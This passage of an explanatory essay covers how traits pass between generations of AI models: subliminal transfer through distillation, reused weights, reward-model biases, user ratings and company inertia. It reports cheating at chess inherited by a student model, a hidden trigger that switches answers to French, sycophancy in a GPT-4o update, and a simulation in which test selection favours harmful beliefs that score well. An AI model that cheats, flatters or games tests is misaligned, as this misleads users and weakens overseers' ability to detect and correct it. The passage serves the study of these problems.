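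Misbehaviour also transferred. In one experiment, the teacher cheated in a chess environment where cheating was the only way to win. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for number sequences tried to cheat in 58 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for the original model. In another, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on the teacher's numbers, the student answered in French for 24 percent of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names.

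Inheritance of this kind can be imprecise. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers preferences for particular colours, cities or animals and measured how much more likely students became to name each of 30 options. In 75 percent of cases, some other option gained more than the teacher's favourite. For example, students of a teacher that liked emerald shifted more towards green than towards emerald. By analogy, a flattering teacher might produce a student that is generally warmer or more inclined to agree, and a test for flattery alone could miss the change.

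None of this shows that a subliminal trait would last through several rounds of distillation. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) points out that this research has concentrated on a single round, and that survival over several still needs investigation. The subliminal route may not matter much for flattery, since ordinary chatbot answers show it openly. It matters more for traits that developers try to filter out.

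### Reusing weights

Anyone can produce a new model without pretraining it from scratch, by downloading one with public weights, training it a little further and publishing the result. The new model keeps whatever the original had learned, except where the extra training changes it. It isn't pretrained on the human corpus again, so corpus stabilization doesn't act a second time.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped these relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository. A few models have very many descendants, and most have none. In one family of 147 models, the original IBM model had eighteen direct offspring, and only two of those had offspring of their own.

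Laufer and colleagues found that models in the same family resembled one another more than random pairs did, but two models with the same parent usually resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Developers seem to change the models they download in similar ways, for example by narrowing a multilingual model to English. So a popular model can have thousands of descendants that all differ from it in the same way. The study compared only descriptions of the models, such as their licence, language and purpose, so it doesn't show whether related models are similarly honest or flattering.

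Reward models, which developers usually build from existing language models, provide better evidence about values. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used reward models to score thousands of one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love". Another, built on Meta's Llama, scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same human preferences. Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about achievement higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher.

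The researchers found the same difference in the pretrained models on which the reward models were built. This supports the first premise of the argument from the corpus, since a lean from pretraining survived later training on human preferences. The lean also persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data. The result also shows how one company's pretraining can affect models that share none of its weights. If many developers build their reward models on Llama, its lean will probably influence every model they train with those reward models, even though they would have chosen Llama for its performance or price.

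### Ratings from users

A popular chatbot collects more ratings than an obscure one, so its developer has more material for training the next version. But the ratings record users' preferences rather than the chatbot's traits, so in the formulas they work like learner bias. Human text limits learner bias much less than it limits selection.

OpenAI's explanation of the flattering GPT-4o update suggests that a competing reward, rather than human writing, had been restraining flattery. The company believes that the reward based on users' clicks and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This implies that flattery was already under pressure to rise before the update.

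To reverse the change, OpenAI first rewrote the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, then spent about a day restoring the previous version. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Users would still be doing the selecting, but this slower measure might favour candour more.

### What companies choose to keep

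Companies write down how they want their models to behave in documents called model specs. OpenAI's looks no more than three months ahead, but Forethought argues that today's choices will probably last much longer, and describes four kinds of inertia:

- Direct inertia requires no human decision. New models learn from earlier models' answers and from what people write about named chatbots.
- Institutional inertia comes from the cost of change inside a company. Many teams have agreed on the existing spec, the training process fits it, and billions of conversations have exposed its faults. A new spec could have unknown ones.
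- User-and-developer inertia arises because people get used to a chatbot and build software that relies on its behaviour. Forethought gives the difficulty OpenAI had in retiring GPT-4o as an example.
- Norm-setting inertia comes from public expectations. If everyone knows that chatbots treat politicians impartially, a company that makes one partisan risks a scandal.

Most of these routes get stronger as a model becomes more successful. A chatbot with more users has a better-tested spec, more software that depends on it and more influence on what people expect of chatbots in general. But people's habits preserve its traits only in existing uses. Forethought points out that AI agents now rarely deal with anyone except their own user, so nobody has settled how honest they should be with other people. The first widely used agents could have a large influence on that.

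Inertia is a form of inheritance, which selection needs for its effects to accumulate, but it also makes traits harder for selection to change. Suppose each company keeps nine tenths of its own last model's level of flattery and lets the new corpus determine the rest. The eventual shift is still aS/(1 − a), as it would be without inertia, but each generation covers only a tenth as much of the remaining distance. Inertia increases the eventual shift only if companies hold on to the behaviour of whichever chatbot is winning, or if companies with unpopular chatbots go out of business. If a candid chatbot sets the expectations, inertia would protect candour in the same way.

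Companies also test models to decide which ones to keep. In Eicher's simulation, a belief is deceptive if it scores well on a test but does harm. A more realistic version of the simulation draws beliefs from three clusters. Beliefs in the benign and deceptive clusters score equally well on average, and those in the neutral cluster score lower. When only 10 percent of beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, 32 percent of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive. The increase is smaller than it looks, because the 32 percent also includes any beliefs from the neutral cluster that score well and do harm. Still, selecting by test score eliminated low-scoring beliefs without distinguishing harmful high scorers from good ones.

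Eicher then replaced some of the beliefs each child inherited with random ones from the full range. These replacements are the simulation's closest equivalent to fresh human text, yet they helped selection. Under strong selection, the average test score was 0.96 with them and 0.70 without them, because they added new beliefs to select from. But each child still differed only slightly from its parent. A model that relearned most of its traits from a human corpus would inherit much less of what earlier selection had favored, so the simulation is a better guide to reused weights and distillation than to pretraining from scratch.

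### Can developers correct what models inherit?

Defenders of the argument from the corpus can reply that developers control most of these routes. They choose the teachers, the weights and the rewards, and can reverse a bad choice within days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The goblins also had a traceable cause, and OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered mentions of creatures out of its training data. Forethought expects narrow, noticeable behaviours like these to be fairly easy to correct, because a company can create training examples that oppose them. It thinks general attitudes could be much harder to change quickly.

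Developers first have to notice the trait. OpenAI's own spec already discouraged sycophancy, but none of its pre-release tests measured it, and the behavioural tests it did run gave good results. The company has since added tests for sycophancy and says that problems with a model's personality can now block a release. Mentions of goblins are easier to measure than flattery because they can be counted, but OpenAI saw the first signs in November 2025 and found the cause only after releasing GPT-5.4 in 2026. By then GPT-5.5 was in training, so the company had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress mentions of the creatures. When generations overlap, a trait can reach the next model before anyone understands where it came from.

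Filtering has limits as well. Forethought cites experiments in which student models acquired a teacher's intentions even after researchers had removed every example of the teacher acting on them. In other experiments, a teacher passed on its favourable view of something even though other models had filtered its answers for exactly that view. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method for finding and blocking subliminal traits that haven't been identified in advance. The researchers tested it on one model with 7 billion parameters. The method relies on the trait showing up consistently across tasks, so it might miss a habit like answering in French only after a woman's name.

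A developer can correct only its own models. If rivals had collected answers from the flattering version of GPT-4o during the few days it was available, those answers would have stayed in the rivals' training data after OpenAI restored the old version.

The company also has to want the correction. Users in OpenAI's trial liked the flattering model, and the complaints that led to its withdrawal came after the release. If the change had been half as large, fewer people might have complained, and OpenAI might have kept the model. In Eicher's simulation, making the tests better at recognising harmful beliefs reduced the deceptive share by 4 percentage points, but it also lowered the models' scores, which would lose customers in a market. Adding new questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs didn't help alone, and it lowered the models' real value. When Eicher combined both measures with random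 new beliefs, the deceptive share fell by 9 points and scores stayed about the same. That is encouraging for developers who keep improving their tests, but every model in the simulation faced the same tests, whereas real companies choose their own.
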